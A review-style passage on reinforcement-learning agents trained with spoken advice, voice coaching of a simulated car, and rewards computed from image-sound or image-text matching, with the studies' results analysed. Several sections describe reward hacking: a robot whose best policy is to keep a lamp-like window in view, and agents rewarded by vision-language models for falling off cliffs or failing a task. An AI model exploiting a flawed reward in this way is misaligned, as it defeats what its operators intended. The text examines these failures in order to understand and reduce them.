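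The reward usually comes from a researcher who didn't know the operator's preferences. If advice only guides the agent's early attempts, the agent may later drift to a different policy that earns more reward. This is fine for an operator who wanted faster training, because the advice led the agent to rewarding states sooner. But an operator who wanted the task done a certain way sees the agent abandon their instructions. Krening and Feigh conclude that, for an operator with this second goal, learning from reward must not overwrite the advice. Only the operator should be able to change it, even if the agent earns less reward.

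In the test game Radiation World, the agent must find an injured person and bring them to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. The shortest route takes 10 steps, runs beside the radiation and earns 102 points. A route that stays further away takes 12 steps and earns 100. An ordinary learner that starts on the longer route can gain two points by switching, but an agent with stored advice stays on it.

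Something has to stop the reward from overriding the operator's wishes, but storing an action for each state is only one way to do it. Another is to add a penalty for walking near radiation to the reward. The highest-scoring route would then also be the one the operator wanted, and the preference would carry over to a new map. However, an operator who can say only "up", "down", "left" and "right" cannot express that penalty. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, describe a third option, in which the agent learns a separate model of the person's instructions and weighs it against its own policy according to how confident it is.

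The agent also can't tell from the word "right" why the operator said it. The operator may want to keep the agent away from the radiation, or may have missed a shortcut. Departing from the advice would defeat the operator's intent in the first case but serve it in the second. Newtonian Action Advice follows the advice in both cases.

### Tests with simulated advisers

Krening and Feigh first replaced the operator with a program that had advice for some or all of the squares. When it had advice for every square and each piece of advice lasted only one step, the agent earned more reward the more often the program gave advice. When each piece of advice lasted 5 steps, two words ("down", then "right") were enough for the shortest route and four words for the safer one. The agent completed both routes from the first episode.

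Following each piece of advice for more than one step helped at first but later hurt when the simulated adviser had advice for every square but gave it only 20% of the time. The agent began by outperforming one that followed advice for a single step, then did worse because it had carried advice into squares beside a wall, stored it there, and kept walking into the wall. Krening and Feigh attribute this to the simulated adviser, since a person who saw the problem would quickly say another word. That is reasonable for such a visible mistake, provided that the operator is still watching.

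In the comparison with Policy Shaping, the program labeled the agent's move "good" if it matched the advice and "bad" if it didn't. Newtonian Action Advice learned faster with input on 20% of steps than Policy Shaping did with input on 98%. But the two kinds of input don't carry the same amount of information, since the advice "right" picks out one of four actions, whereas "bad" only counts against one.

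### Tests with people

Krening and Feigh argue that people will stop using an agent that frustrates them, and a simulated adviser can't become frustrated. They therefore asked 24 people aged 18 to 62 to train both agents in Radiation World by voice, with half starting on each agent. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, lists a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran among the participants. Participants could say only the four directions to the advice agent. They could praise or criticise the Policy Shaping agent in their own words, and sentiment analysis sorted the remarks into positive and negative. They trained each agent until it did what they intended or they wanted to stop.

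After working with each agent, the participants rated five aspects of the experience from 0 to 10. "Transparency" meant how clear it was what the agent did with their input, and "immediacy" meant how quickly the agent responded.

| Measure | Newtonian Action Advice compared with Policy Shaping | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | lower | 0.005 |
| Perceived performance | higher | 0.035 |
| Transparency | higher | 0.00001 |
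| Immediacy | higher | 0.000002 |
| Perceived intelligence | higher | 0.0001 |
| Average reward | higher | 0.0000003 |
| Training time | shorter | 0.0008 |
| Steps per episode | fewer | 0.004 |
| Number of spoken inputs | no significant difference | 0.26 |

Perceived performance, which Krening and Feigh interpret as how well the agent did the task as the person intended, is the measure closest to the operator's intent. But it has the weakest evidence of the five ratings. A strict correction for chance findings across nine tests lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0056, and the result for frustration still meets it while the result for perceived performance doesn't.

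The experiment also doesn't test the argument for binding advice, that obedience is worth some loss of reward, because the obedient agent earned more reward as well. The agents also differed in several ways. The obedient agent received instructions about its next move while the other received judgements of its last one, and only the obedient agent stored its input and acted on it for several steps.

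Participants' comments suggest that control mattered. One participant reported feeling powerless to keep the Policy Shaping agent from jumping into the radioactive pit (Feigh and Krening, 2018, *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of slides on the same research). People could only judge that agent's past moves, so they could not correct a mistake until the agent had made it.

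In a second experiment, also with 24 people, Feigh and Krening came closer to isolating the effect of obedience by comparing four agents that all learned from spoken directions. The first followed each piece of advice for five steps, the second for one step, the third only with a certain probability, and the fourth after a two-second delay. The five-step agent was the least frustrating, and the delayed agent was the most frustrating.

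Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), repeated the comparison in mazes that people could see only in part, with advice given by arrow keys. Twenty-four people took part in a maze without hazards, and 30 in a maze with water to avoid. The agent that followed advice only 60% of the time again did badly, with lower ratings than the others. When people explained their frustration, 67% in the first maze and 50% in the second mentioned whether the agent had followed their advice. Unlike in the earlier comparison, the delayed agent caused the least frustration in the maze with water, perhaps because people needed the time to think.

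Frustration is a useful measure of whether people feel in control, but it can't replace checking the outcome, because an agent that promptly obeys a bad instruction may not frustrate anyone until the consequences appear.

### When the advice is wrong

Suppose the cup is at the left end of the five-cell corridor, but the operator confuses the two ends and says "right" while the robot is in the middle cell. If the advice applies to a single move, as in Cruz and colleagues' system, the robot loses two moves and can still learn the way. If the robot stores the advice, it goes right from the middle cell on every later run. It has to go left from that cell to reach the cup, so it never gets there, whatever it learns in the other cells. Its value estimate for going right falls, but the stored advice overrides the estimate.

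One safeguard is to let the agent disregard some advice. Cruz varied how often a learner obeyed and found that fully obedient learners earned the most when the advice was consistently right, while less obedient learners did better when much of it was wrong. But people in the experiments above found it frustrating when the agent sometimes ignored their instructions.

Correct advice can also go wrong if the agent's description of a state omits something important. Suppose the robot has to fetch the cup from the left end and carry it to the right end. In the middle cell, the operator says "left" on the way out and "right" on the way back. If the state records only the robot's position, "right" overwrites "left", and on the next run the robot walks away from the cup. Adding whether the robot is holding the cup fixes this, but each added detail splits one situation into several. In Griffith and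 colleagues' Pac-Man, the state includes the ghost's position and direction and the remaining food, so advice stored for a square would apply only when all of these matched. A robot that used raw camera images as its states would almost never see the same state twice. It would have to judge which situations are similar enough to share advice, and it could then apply advice where the operator never meant it.

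Misheard words are hard to correct. Suppose a robot in a long corridor should go left, advice lasts five steps, and the recogniser mistakes "left" for "right". The robot walks five cells to the right and stores "right" for each of the five cells it leaves. The operator repeats "left", and the recogniser now identifies it correctly. The robot stores "left" for the sixth cell and walks back five steps, but the five wrong entries remain because carried-over advice fills only empty entries. Back in the first cell, the robot follows the stored "right" and walks to the sixth cell again. It then steps back and forth between the fifth and sixth cells.

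To remove the original error, the operator has to say "left" while the robot is in the first cell. Griffith and colleagues describe an earlier system by Thomaz and Breazeal in which negative feedback sent the agent back to its previous state, which would help here. Without such a feature, errors remain even with a good recogniser. If it mishears 5% of words, an operator who gives 20 pieces of advice has a 64% chance of storing at least one wrong entry.

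The agent can also filter advice before acting on it. In a later version of the table-cleaning system, Cruz combined speech with hand gestures and calculated a confidence value for each piece of advice. When speech and gesture have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.90 if they indicate the same instruction but only 0.09 if they indicate different ones, in which case the robot can ignore the advice. The robot also rejected advice if it predicted that the action would make the task impossible to finish. This check can catch an instruction to drop the sponge in the wrong place, but it would let through a "right" that should have been "left" whenever the robot could still turn around.

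## A simulated car coached by voice

In *Incorporating Voice Instructions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2022) let a coach tell a reinforcement-learning agent what to do next and comment on what it has just done. The agent learns to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Ten times a second, it receives a front-camera image and its own speed, and sets the steering, throttle and brake. The coach's directions briefly replace the agent's own actions, and praise or criticism changes its reward.

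The agent's policy is a neural network, which applies what it learns from one camera image to similar ones. It learns with PPO, which works poorly when someone else chooses the actions. The coach's comments also arrive late, and the system needed two changes to deal with these problems.

### From remarks to numbers

To find out what coaches say, Wang and colleagues asked six people familiar with machine learning and driving to imagine they were teaching at a driving school and to talk freely while watching videos of simulated cars. Some cars were untrained and crashed a lot, some were half-trained and wobbled along the lane, some had finished training, and some ran on the simulator's autopilot. The researchers transcribed the 20 recordings, sorted the remarks into categories and gave the most common categories a numerical effect.

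| Remark | Category | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "To the left." | Turn left | Steering set to −0.2 |
| "That's too much oscillation." | Go straight | Steering set to 0 |
| "Go go, a bit faster." | Speed up | Throttle raised by 0.15 |
| "Stop sign." | Stop | Brake fully on |
| "Cool!" | Great | Reward of 30 |
| "Oh, no." | Bad | Reward of −10 |
| "What are you doing?" | Terrible | Reward of −30 |
| "You blew another red light." | Mistake | Reward of −30 |

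Steering ranges from −1 to 1, and "left" always steers at a fifth of the maximum. A coach can't ask for a sharper turn, and repeating the word only makes the turn longer.

Some of these categories capture what the speaker meant, not just what they said. A complaint about oscillation, for example, becomes an instruction to hold the wheel straight. But two further categories, explanations and descriptions of the scene, have no effect. "Stop sign" applies the brake, but "There's a stop sign" counts as a description and does nothing. A remark that the car didn't need to stop counts as an explanation, although a human learner would take it as criticism.

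### One remark on its way to the car

When the coach says "take left" during live coaching, Google's cloud service transcribes it, and a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, assigns the transcript to "turn left". The software then replaces the agent's steering with −0.2 for a set number of seconds. It stores the coach's action in the training data as if it were the agent's own, together with the reward that followed. If the turn led to a high reward, the agent becomes more likely to steer that way in similar scenes.

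Wang and colleagues cite a word error rate of 6.9% for the recogniser, but that figure comes from Google, not from coaching sessions. Their classifier was right 94.4% of the time, so it put about one remark in 18 into the wrong category. The two accuracies shouldn't be multiplied, because one counts words and the other counts remarks. If word errors were independent, a five-word remark would come through intact only 70% of the time (0.931⁵), but many errors don't matter. "Take left, take left, left" is still clear if the recogniser misses a word or two, whereas a single shouted "left" is lost if it misses that word.

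### Learning from an action the agent didn't choose

PPO lets the agent drive for a while and then adjusts the policy in many small steps, using the record of that driving. For each recorded action it computes the ratio

η = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

where π_old is the policy that did the driving and π_new is the version under adjustment. PPO multiplies the ratio by the action's advantage, here an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state, and changes the policy to raise the total. An action that the new policy would take twice as often therefore counts double.

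This calculation assumes that π_old chose the action, but the coach may pick one that the agent would almost never have tried. Suppose the agent would have steered left with probability 0.001, and an adjustment raises this to 0.01. The agent still hardly ever steers left, yet the ratio is 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, and a few such entries can dominate the update. Wang and colleagues put a floor of 0.05 under the old probability:

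η = π_new(a | s) / max(π_old(a | s), 0.05)

The ratio is now 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.

PPO normally has limits of its own, typically at ratios of 0.8 and 1.2. It stops reinforcing an action that turned out well once the ratio passes 1.2, but no upper limit applies to an action that turned out badly, so a ratio of 10 makes the penalty ten times as large. The explosion is therefore mainly a danger when the coach's instruction led to a poor result.

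If these limits stay in place, the floor also affects what the agent learns from good instructions. Without the floor, PPO stops encouraging the left turn when its probability reaches 0.0012, or 1.2 times the old value. The floor raises that limit to 0.06, so the agent can get further with an unfamiliar manoeuvre in one round of training, although each step is smaller. However, the floor also stops PPO from discouraging a rare action that turned out badly, because the action's ratio is already below 0.8, but this does little harm as long as the action stays rare.

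Wang and colleagues did not derive the value of 0.05. They found it helpful in practice, but they report no comparison with and without the floor. In theory, the denominator should be the probability that whoever chose the action would choose it. If the coach always says "left" at this bend, that probability is 1 and the ratio is 0.01, so the floor still gives the coach's action 20 times the theoretical weight. Steering is also continuous, so a real policy has probability densities instead of probabilities. Because their size depends on the units, 0.05 may not suit another car.

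Other researchers avoid the ratio by using off-policy algorithms, which can learn from an action regardless of who chose it. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a person takes over from a driving agent when it errs. Training then raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the overruled action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes another off-policy method, RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward. RLIF relaxes the assumption that the person's own action is nearly optimal, so it would suit a coach whose every "left" becomes −0.2.

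### Feedback that arrives late

The car keeps moving while the software transcribes and classifies a remark such as "oh, no". If the delay is 1.5 seconds, then at ten steps per second the remark arrives 15 steps after the moment it refers to, and a car doing 15 km/h has travelled about 6 metres. Wang and colleagues therefore use a preset delay to assign a spoken reward to an earlier step. (Their printed formula divides the delay by the frame rate, but converting seconds into steps requires multiplying.) This correction can't help with commands, because a late "left" turns the wheel wherever the car is by then.

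The system doesn't simply add the coach's number to the reward for that earlier step. It uses the number to change the reward function. The reward for an ordinary step combines three scores, each at most 1, for speed, for direction and for closeness to the centre of the road. As printed, the formula amounts to a weighted sum:

r = β₁·r_speed + β₂·r_direction + β₃·r_centre

After each remark, a regression adjusts the formula's three weights so that its output for the earlier step matches the coach's number. The new weights apply from that step until the next remark. A single remark can therefore change the reward for many steps, whereas the operator's "excellent" to the 2010 robot changed the reward for only one.

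This can go wrong. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the car has the right speed and direction but is halfway to the edge of the permitted zone, so its scores are 1, 1 and 0.5 and its reward is 2.5. The coach, unhappy with the car's position, says "oh, no", which counts as a reward of −10. The smallest change to the weights that produces this reward makes them about −4.6, −4.6 and −1.8. The weight on position changes least because the position score was the lowest. At the same speed and direction, a car in the centre of the road now gets −10.9 and a car halfway to the edge gets −10, so the agent is rewarded for staying away from the centre.

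Further remarks about other situations would correct much of this, since a single number can't determine three weights. But they wouldn't help with red lights, because none of the three scores depends on traffic lights. "You blew another red light" can only change the weights on speed, direction and position.

A fixed delay is also a crude assumption, because people's reaction times vary. Ignoring the delay can be even worse, since the experiments in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) showed that human feedback can harm learning if the agent treats it as immediate. Assuming that the delay follows a probability distribution worked in those experiments, even when the real delays followed a different distribution. However, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review, warns that a mismatch between assumed and real delays can greatly affect performance. It also points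 out that some feedback comes early, as when a person objects just before a collision. An agent that corrects for delay would then assign the objection to an earlier moment, when nothing was wrong.

### How well the coached car drove

Wang and colleagues compared the coached agent with the same agent trained without voice and tested each task 100 times. In the table, the numbers after "±" are standard deviations.

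| Measure | Without voice | With voice |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following, successes in 100 runs | 60 | 100 |
| Share of lap completed, empty streets | 18.65% ± 6.89 | 42.95% ± 10.24 |
| Average distance from lane centre, empty streets | 0.5 ± 0.07 | 0.4 ± 0.03 |
| Avoiding vehicles and pedestrians, successes in 100 runs | 57 | 73 |
| Share of lap completed, in traffic | 16.85% ± 8.52 | 18.88% ± 6.40 |

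The paper's text gives the best rival's lane-following score as 57, but that score belongs to a different algorithm, and the table lists 60 for the same agent without coaching. The coached car also got 63% further round the lap than its rivals, according to the text, but this compares it only with the best rival, which completed 26.29% of the lap. It got 2.3 times as far as its own uncoached version.

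The learning curves suggest why. Coaching began after 15 rounds of training, each with three drives. The uncoached agent never got past a bend that takes 30 to 60 suitable actions in a row, which random exploration almost never produces. The coach could guide the car through the bend by voice, and the reward it earned on the road beyond then reinforced the turn. Training took less than an hour for both agents.

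Voice helped much less in traffic. The lap gain of about two percentage points is small compared with the standard deviations of 6 to 9 points. The rise from 57 to 73 successes is more convincing, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent. But repeated tests of a trained agent don't show how much the result would vary with another coach or another round of training. The delay may explain part of the weaker result, because there is little time to transcribe "stop" when a pedestrian steps into the road.

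These results are stronger evidence for human help during training than for speech in particular. The experiment did not test a coach who gave the same commands by keyboard, or one who gave only commands or only praise. In the tables, Deep COACH, an earlier method in which a person gives simple positive or negative feedback, succeeded in 21 of 100 lane-following runs. That fits the idea that the commands were the valuable part of the coaching, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

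### Whether the coach got what they wanted

All of these measures concern driving, and none covers whether the coach got what they wanted. The difference hardly matters for lane following, because presumably any coach wants the car to stay in its lane, but it matters more for preferences. If a coach keeps saying "you need to slow down" before bends, the lap score doesn't show whether the finished agent slows down there. A direct test would have two coaches with opposite preferences each train a car, then check whether the cars differ as the coaches intended.

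The agent's policy also has no command input, so once the coaching stops, the trained network cannot turn left on request. Wang and colleagues suggest that owners could keep coaching a car at home, but the car would still be learning a habit rather than learning to follow commands.

The evidence about coaches is also thin. Six people, all familiar with machine learning, made the recordings, and the paper doesn't state how many people coached the car live. Someone who has never trained an agent might give fewer commands and longer explanations, which the system ignores.

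### Telling a trained car what to do

Recent research mostly concerns passengers directing a car that can already drive. Commercial voice control has started with cabin features. In September 2026, passengers in Tesla's driverless Cybercab in Austin could change the climate, music and video by talking to the chatbot Grok, according to International Business Times Australia's *Tesla Tells Cybercab Riders to Talk to Grok*. Elon Musk called voice control of the vehicle itself "just a bit too early". Gasgoo's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* describes a system announced by the Chinese carmaker that accepts the driving commands "Slow down" and "Take the left lane".

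*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) is the closest successor to the coached car, and also combines speech with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the passenger's request, and a language model reduces it to "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks the passenger to confirm. The command then becomes one of the eight numbers in the agent's input, which also include the speed limit and the distance to the car ahead. During training, each command had its own reward. "Fast" gave more reward for speed, "comfort" penalised sudden changes in acceleration, and "stop" subtracted 50 points whenever the agent held or increased its speed. There are two agents, one for fast and one for comfortable driving, and both learned to stop on command.

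The language model classified 32 of 33 requests correctly. It misclassified the other, a request to stop, as "comfort", which is about the worst mistake it could make. The confirmation question gives the passenger a chance to catch such a mistake, but delays every emergency stop by one exchange. Neither agent caused a collision in 25 test runs, and both stopped reliably when told to.

It is less clear whether "fast" gives passengers what they want. Fast trips averaged 352 simulated seconds and comfortable ones 362, so a passenger running late would save ten seconds on a six-minute ride. Traffic and red lights presumably limited both agents. The gap to the car ahead differed more, averaging 3.0 seconds in fast mode and 6.4 in comfort mode. A passenger who asks for speed and feels the car brake can't tell whether the system got the request wrong or is responding to a red light, so Braoui and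 colleagues added a language model that explains such conflicts. They judged its explanations only from examples.

In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) come closer to measuring intent, although their commands are written and they don't train the driving policy by reinforcement learning. Every half second, one model predicts what each of up to five manoeuvres would lead to over the next two seconds, and a commercial decision model called Jev then picks one. In simulated motorway merging, these predictions cut the share of drives with a collision from 26.0% to 2.4%.

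Qu and colleagues compared each commanded drive with one in the same scene without a command. A request to go faster or slower had to change the average speed by at least 2 metres per second, for example, and a request to stop had to bring the car below 1 metre per second. By these criteria, the system did what the passenger intended in 93% of trials with 24 free-form commands. On the first ten scenes, success fell from 90% to 65% when the driving step received the passenger's raw words instead of commands translated into categories, mainly because of paraphrases and requests in Chinese.

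Comparison with an uncommanded drive also avoids crediting commands with some behaviour that would have happened anyway. When passengers asked the car to let another vehicle merge, that vehicle got ahead in 92.5% of runs, but it also got ahead in 75% of runs without the request. The criteria are still coarse. The three most urgent of seven graded commands all produced speeds of about 26 metres per second, so "as fast as you possibly can" had no more effect than a milder request.

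*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) tested a vision-language planner on recordings of real drives. The planner received written passenger instructions, and its error was the distance between its predicted path and the one the human driver took. With about twenty scenes excluded for wildly wrong predictions, adding an instruction raised the average error slightly, from 2.879 to 2.929. Using the best instruction for each scene lowered it to 2.732, but the best instruction was chosen for its low error, and taking the best of several noisy predictions lowers the error even if the wording makes no difference. Instructions of up to four words, the sort people call out in a moving car, raised the error from 3.001 to 3.323.

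*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding test. It ran vision-language-action models for driving through each scene twice in the CARLA simulator, with conflicting written instructions that were both safe and possible, such as to turn left and to go straight on. A system completes a pair only if it follows both instructions, so a car that always turns left completes none. The test used 64 pairs of instructions, with three wordings of each instruction. Across the six main systems, 93.2% of successful runs came from pairs in which the system failed the other run. The highest success rate for single instructions was 12.24%, from a system that completed no pairs. The highest rate for pairs was 1.04%, reached by two systems. One of them was *SimLingo* (2025), whose training includes a task designed to align language with action.

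Good driving scores didn't predict whether a system would follow instructions. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, a model called Alpamayo 1.5 stayed on the road without a collision in every run and scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress along the reference path, but it completed none of the 30 pairs. The scores reported for the coached car in 2022 were also driving scores. Wording mattered too, as no system in CARLA completed both halves of a pair under all three phrasings.

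## Robots rewarded when what they see matches what they heard

A person who trains an agent with praise or directions has to keep talking while it learns. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2023) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tried to avoid this by having the robot calculate its own reward. In *A Data-Efficient Visual-Audio Representation with Intuitive Fine-tuning for Voice-Controlled Robots*, they trained a network to measure how well a camera image matches a spoken command, then used the match as the reward for reinforcement learning. For example, the robot hears "switch on the lamp" once, at the start of a run, and earns reward whenever its camera shows a lit lamp.

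The network works on the sound itself, without a transcript, so a command doesn't have to be speech. In some tests the command was a musical note, the noise of a jackhammer or the ring of an alarm clock.

### Pictures and sounds on one sphere

The first stage of training uses pairs of images and sounds. When the simulated robot sees a lit lamp, for example, the simulator plays "Switch on the lamp" and labels the pair with an intent from a fixed list. One half of the network turns the image into a vector, and the other half does the same for the sound. The software scales both vectors to length 1, so their dot product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

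Contrastive learning then moves the vectors so that images and sounds with the same intent end up close together, and those with different intents end up far apart. For an item k and a matching item p, the training loss is

−log [ exp(z_k · z_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_k · z_j / τ) ]

where z is an item's vector, the sum covers every other item in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest items dominate the sum. The fraction is the matching item's share of the total similarity, and training pushes it up. Suppose the batch contains a picture of a lit lamp and two commands, and τ is 1. If the picture starts with a dot product of 0.2 with "switch on the lamp" and 0.5 with "turn on the TV", the right command's share is 43%. If training changes the dot products to 0.96 and −0.6, the share rises to 83%.

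### From match to reward

In the second stage the network stays fixed, and PPO, the algorithm that also trained the coached car, trains the robot's policy. The reward at each step is

r = v_image · v_command

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, and the picture of the lit lamp is at (0.8, 0.6). If the command "switch on the lamp" is at (0.6, 0.8), the reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the operator had instead said "turn on the TV", and that command were at (0, −1), the reward for the same picture would be −0.6.

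Most of what a robot sees has nothing to do with any command. But every point on the sphere is close to some possible command, so a picture of a blank wall might land at (1, 0) and give the robot a reward of 0.6 for the lamp command. Chang and colleagues call such scenes "empty intents" and train the network to recognise them and set their vectors to zero, the centre of the sphere, where the reward is 0 for every command.

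A run lasts a fixed number of steps (50 in the household simulator), even if the robot succeeds sooner. Ignoring discounting, a robot that has the lit lamp in view from step 11 onwards collects a total reward of 40 × 0.96 = 38.4, while one that takes until step 41 collects 9.6. The reward therefore encourages the robot to get the lit lamp in view quickly and keep looking at it.

The team tried a flat policy, which uses a single network for all tasks, and a hierarchical one, which has several networks. The software chooses between those networks by finding the intent whose training examples are, on average, closest to the command. The hierarchical policy did better when the tasks needed different skills, such as working a switch and picking up a pill case, but the flat one was slightly better when every task meant moving a gripper to one of four objects in a row.

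### Results in familiar and unfamiliar rooms

The household simulator has furnished living rooms and five tasks: switching a floor lamp on or off, switching a television on or off, and finding a pillow. The main comparisons were with a cascade, an agent trained on raw sound with a hand-written reward, and an earlier version of the system from *Learning Visual-Audio Representations for Voice-Controlled Robots* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). All the test commands were new recordings.

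| Method | Success in training rooms | Success in unfamiliar rooms | After about 253 new labels per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade (transcription, then language understanding) | 66.0% | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| Raw sound with hand-written reward | 68.0% | 18.4% | 19.8% |
| 2021 version | 65.6% | 19.6% | 57.9% |
| 2023 version, flat | 72.4% | 20.8% | 85.8% |
| 2023 version, hierarchical | 76.8% | 23.2% | 88.4% |
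| Agent told the correct intent | 79.2% | not tested | not tested |

In the training rooms, an agent that always knew the correct intent succeeded 79.2% of the time. The hierarchical version came within 2.4 percentage points of that. The cascade was 13.2 points behind, but a better speech recogniser could remove most of that gap. Its recogniser, Mozilla DeepSpeech, sometimes transcribed "Play the music" as "by the music", and the cascade identified the right intent only 86.0% of the time. If it failed whenever it got the intent wrong and otherwise matched the informed agent, it would succeed 0.86 × 79.2% = 68.1% of the time, close to the measured 66.0%.

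A second reward term also contributed to the 76.8%. In the training rooms, the simulator played the matching sound whenever the robot saw the right scene, and the robot earned extra reward if that sound resembled the command. This comes close to giving the robot a direct signal of success. Chang and colleagues tested the term in 2021 and found a success rate of 71.0% with it and 61.5% without it. The finished policy doesn't need these sounds, and the team left them out when retraining in new rooms.

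Success dropped to 23.2% with both new furniture and new speakers, so the result doesn't show which was harder. After retraining, success was higher than in the training rooms, and even higher than the fully informed agent's 79.2%. But the tests are not equivalent, because the original policy had to work in 20 rooms, whereas the team retrained a separate copy for each new room and tested it there.

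The comparison after retraining also depends on what counts as a label. Chang and colleagues count every check of the simulator's state, such as whether the lamp is on, and the agent with the hand-written reward uses about three labels per step. Its 253 labels ran out after roughly 84 steps, while the robot with the matching reward used its labels only to update the network and then trained for a million steps. This way of counting is reasonable for a real home, where someone would have to check the lamp. But it left the agent with the hand-written reward barely retrained, so that agent's 19.8% is weak evidence of how well it could learn with a cheap sensor on the lamp.

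### Retraining with the owner's voice

To adapt the robot to a new home, the owner shows it things and says what they are or what command they go with. The owner doesn't have to type a transcript, choose a category or write a reward function. The 2021 version needed a wrong command as well as a right one for each picture. When the robot saw a cone, for example, it had to hear that this was a cone and not a sphere.

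The drawback of dropping the wrong command is that the software can no longer identify which intent a recording belongs to. It therefore treats each picture's own recording as the only match and everything else in the batch as a mismatch. If the batch contains two pictures of lit lamps, training pushes them apart, and this must happen often with only five tasks. The researchers mixed the new pairs with some of the original data, and the intents still formed fairly separate clusters in their plots.

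The robot then practises alone, picking one of the recorded commands at random for each run. More labels and more practice both improved the results. After a million steps in the household simulator, the flat policy reached 56.3% with 80 labels, 68.4% with 160 and 85.8% with 250. With 250 labels but only 100,000 steps, it reached 58.6%.

The team also tried this on a real robot arm facing a mug, a soup can, a pudding box and an orange. A typical command was "Would you mind giving me the fourth object". The flat policy succeeded in 15 of 80 tests (18.8%) straight from simulation, and in 63 of 80 (78.8%) after retraining with 300 pairs. Collecting the pairs and retraining took an hour. The retraining included about 2,200 steps of practice, or 110 attempts of 20 steps each, and the success rate was 40% halfway through.

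Researchers did the hour of work that produced this large gain, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need user studies to find out whether people find the process easy. An owner might photograph the lamp from only one angle, or forget to include scenes that show nothing relevant, which the network needs to recognise empty intents. The sample commands listed for the arm also came from a text-to-speech program, so they don't include mumbling or mid-sentence changes of mind.

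### What the match leaves out

The network recognizes only the intents it was trained on. The recorded commands for the household simulator include "Put on the music" and "Bring shoes", although the tasks involve a television and a pillow, so the recordings apparently stood in for commands that the dataset lacked. This works because the network learns whatever pairings the researchers give it. It also means that the robot cannot respond properly to a request outside the list. The software sets a command's vector to zero only if there is no sound, so "make some coffee" or a cough is still mapped to a point on the sphere, and the hierarchical policy runs the closest skill.

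A more basic problem is that the reward measures resemblance to a goal picture. Suppose the network mistakes a bright window for a lit lamp and gives it a reward of 0.5 per step. A robot that has the window in view from step 6 of a 50-step run collects 45 × 0.5 = 22.5. If finding the lamp and switching it on takes 30 steps, doing the task earns only 20 × 0.96 = 19.2. The best policy is to keep the window in view, and discounting favors it further because its reward comes sooner. The match is the robot's only reward, so there is no separate task reward that could outweigh the mistake, as there was with spoken praise.

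The success rates above don't depend on the match, because testers counted a run as successful only if the robot had carried out the command. They show that such mistakes did not ruin training in these rooms. But an owner at home has no simulator to check the result, and the robot's own score would still be high despite such a mistake.

Long tasks cause a different difficulty, because the robot may earn nothing until it sees something that resembles the goal. If the pill case is in a closed drawer, the robot has to open the drawer first. Setting the reward for empty scenes to zero probably makes this problem worse. In the 2021 version, a picture of the gripper just beside the first block fell between the "first block" and "empty" clusters, so the reward could rise as the gripper approached. Chang and colleagues list the sparse reward as a limitation and suggest adding other rewards for exploration.

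### Matching images with typed instructions

Later researchers have mostly used typed instructions and large pretrained networks, which removes the fixed list. One widely used network, CLIP, matches images with text. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a single agent that learned thousands of goals from an off-the-shelf CLIP model, without access to the true reward during training. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also used CLIP's similarity score as the reward, and its simulated humanoid could learn the main tasks only with the largest public CLIP model. However, general knowledge of images and text doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In the Illinois household simulator, an agent rewarded by CLIP succeeded just 10.8% of the time.

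*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines why such rewards fail. Similarity scores stayed high when the researchers negated an instruction, swapped the order of two steps or cut off half the task. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had to fetch a key and leave the room earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. When the researchers introduced errors artificially, adding small undeserved rewards did more harm than leaving out some deserved ones.

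Their remedy gives a reward only once per instruction, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and reduces the reward for instructions the network seems to detect all the time. In the example above, the window would earn no reward with a threshold of 0.9. With one of the two reward models they tested, the remedy raised the agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5 in a navigation game but lowered it from 9.4 to 8.0 in a survival game. A strict threshold also removes rewards for partial progress, which some tasks need.

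A model asked for a verdict instead of a similarity score can still reward a robot for failing. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had put a nut in place. The robot collected more and more reward but never completed the task. The researchers then had a second model rewrite the instruction until the first model made fewer mistakes on a few demonstrations. For a task that involved moving a can, this cut the rate of undeserved rewards on the demonstrations from 26.1% to zero, but the first model missed 31.2% of true successes. Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better, including a real one that had to put a lid on a pot.

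Wording is a particular concern for spoken commands because people rarely phrase a request the same way twice. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models the same robot recording with differently worded versions of the same instruction. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the result, general-purpose models judged between 16.4% and 60.7% of recordings a success under one wording and a failure under another. For two models trained specifically to score robots, the figures were 8.6% and 11.4%.

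### When success and mistakes rise together

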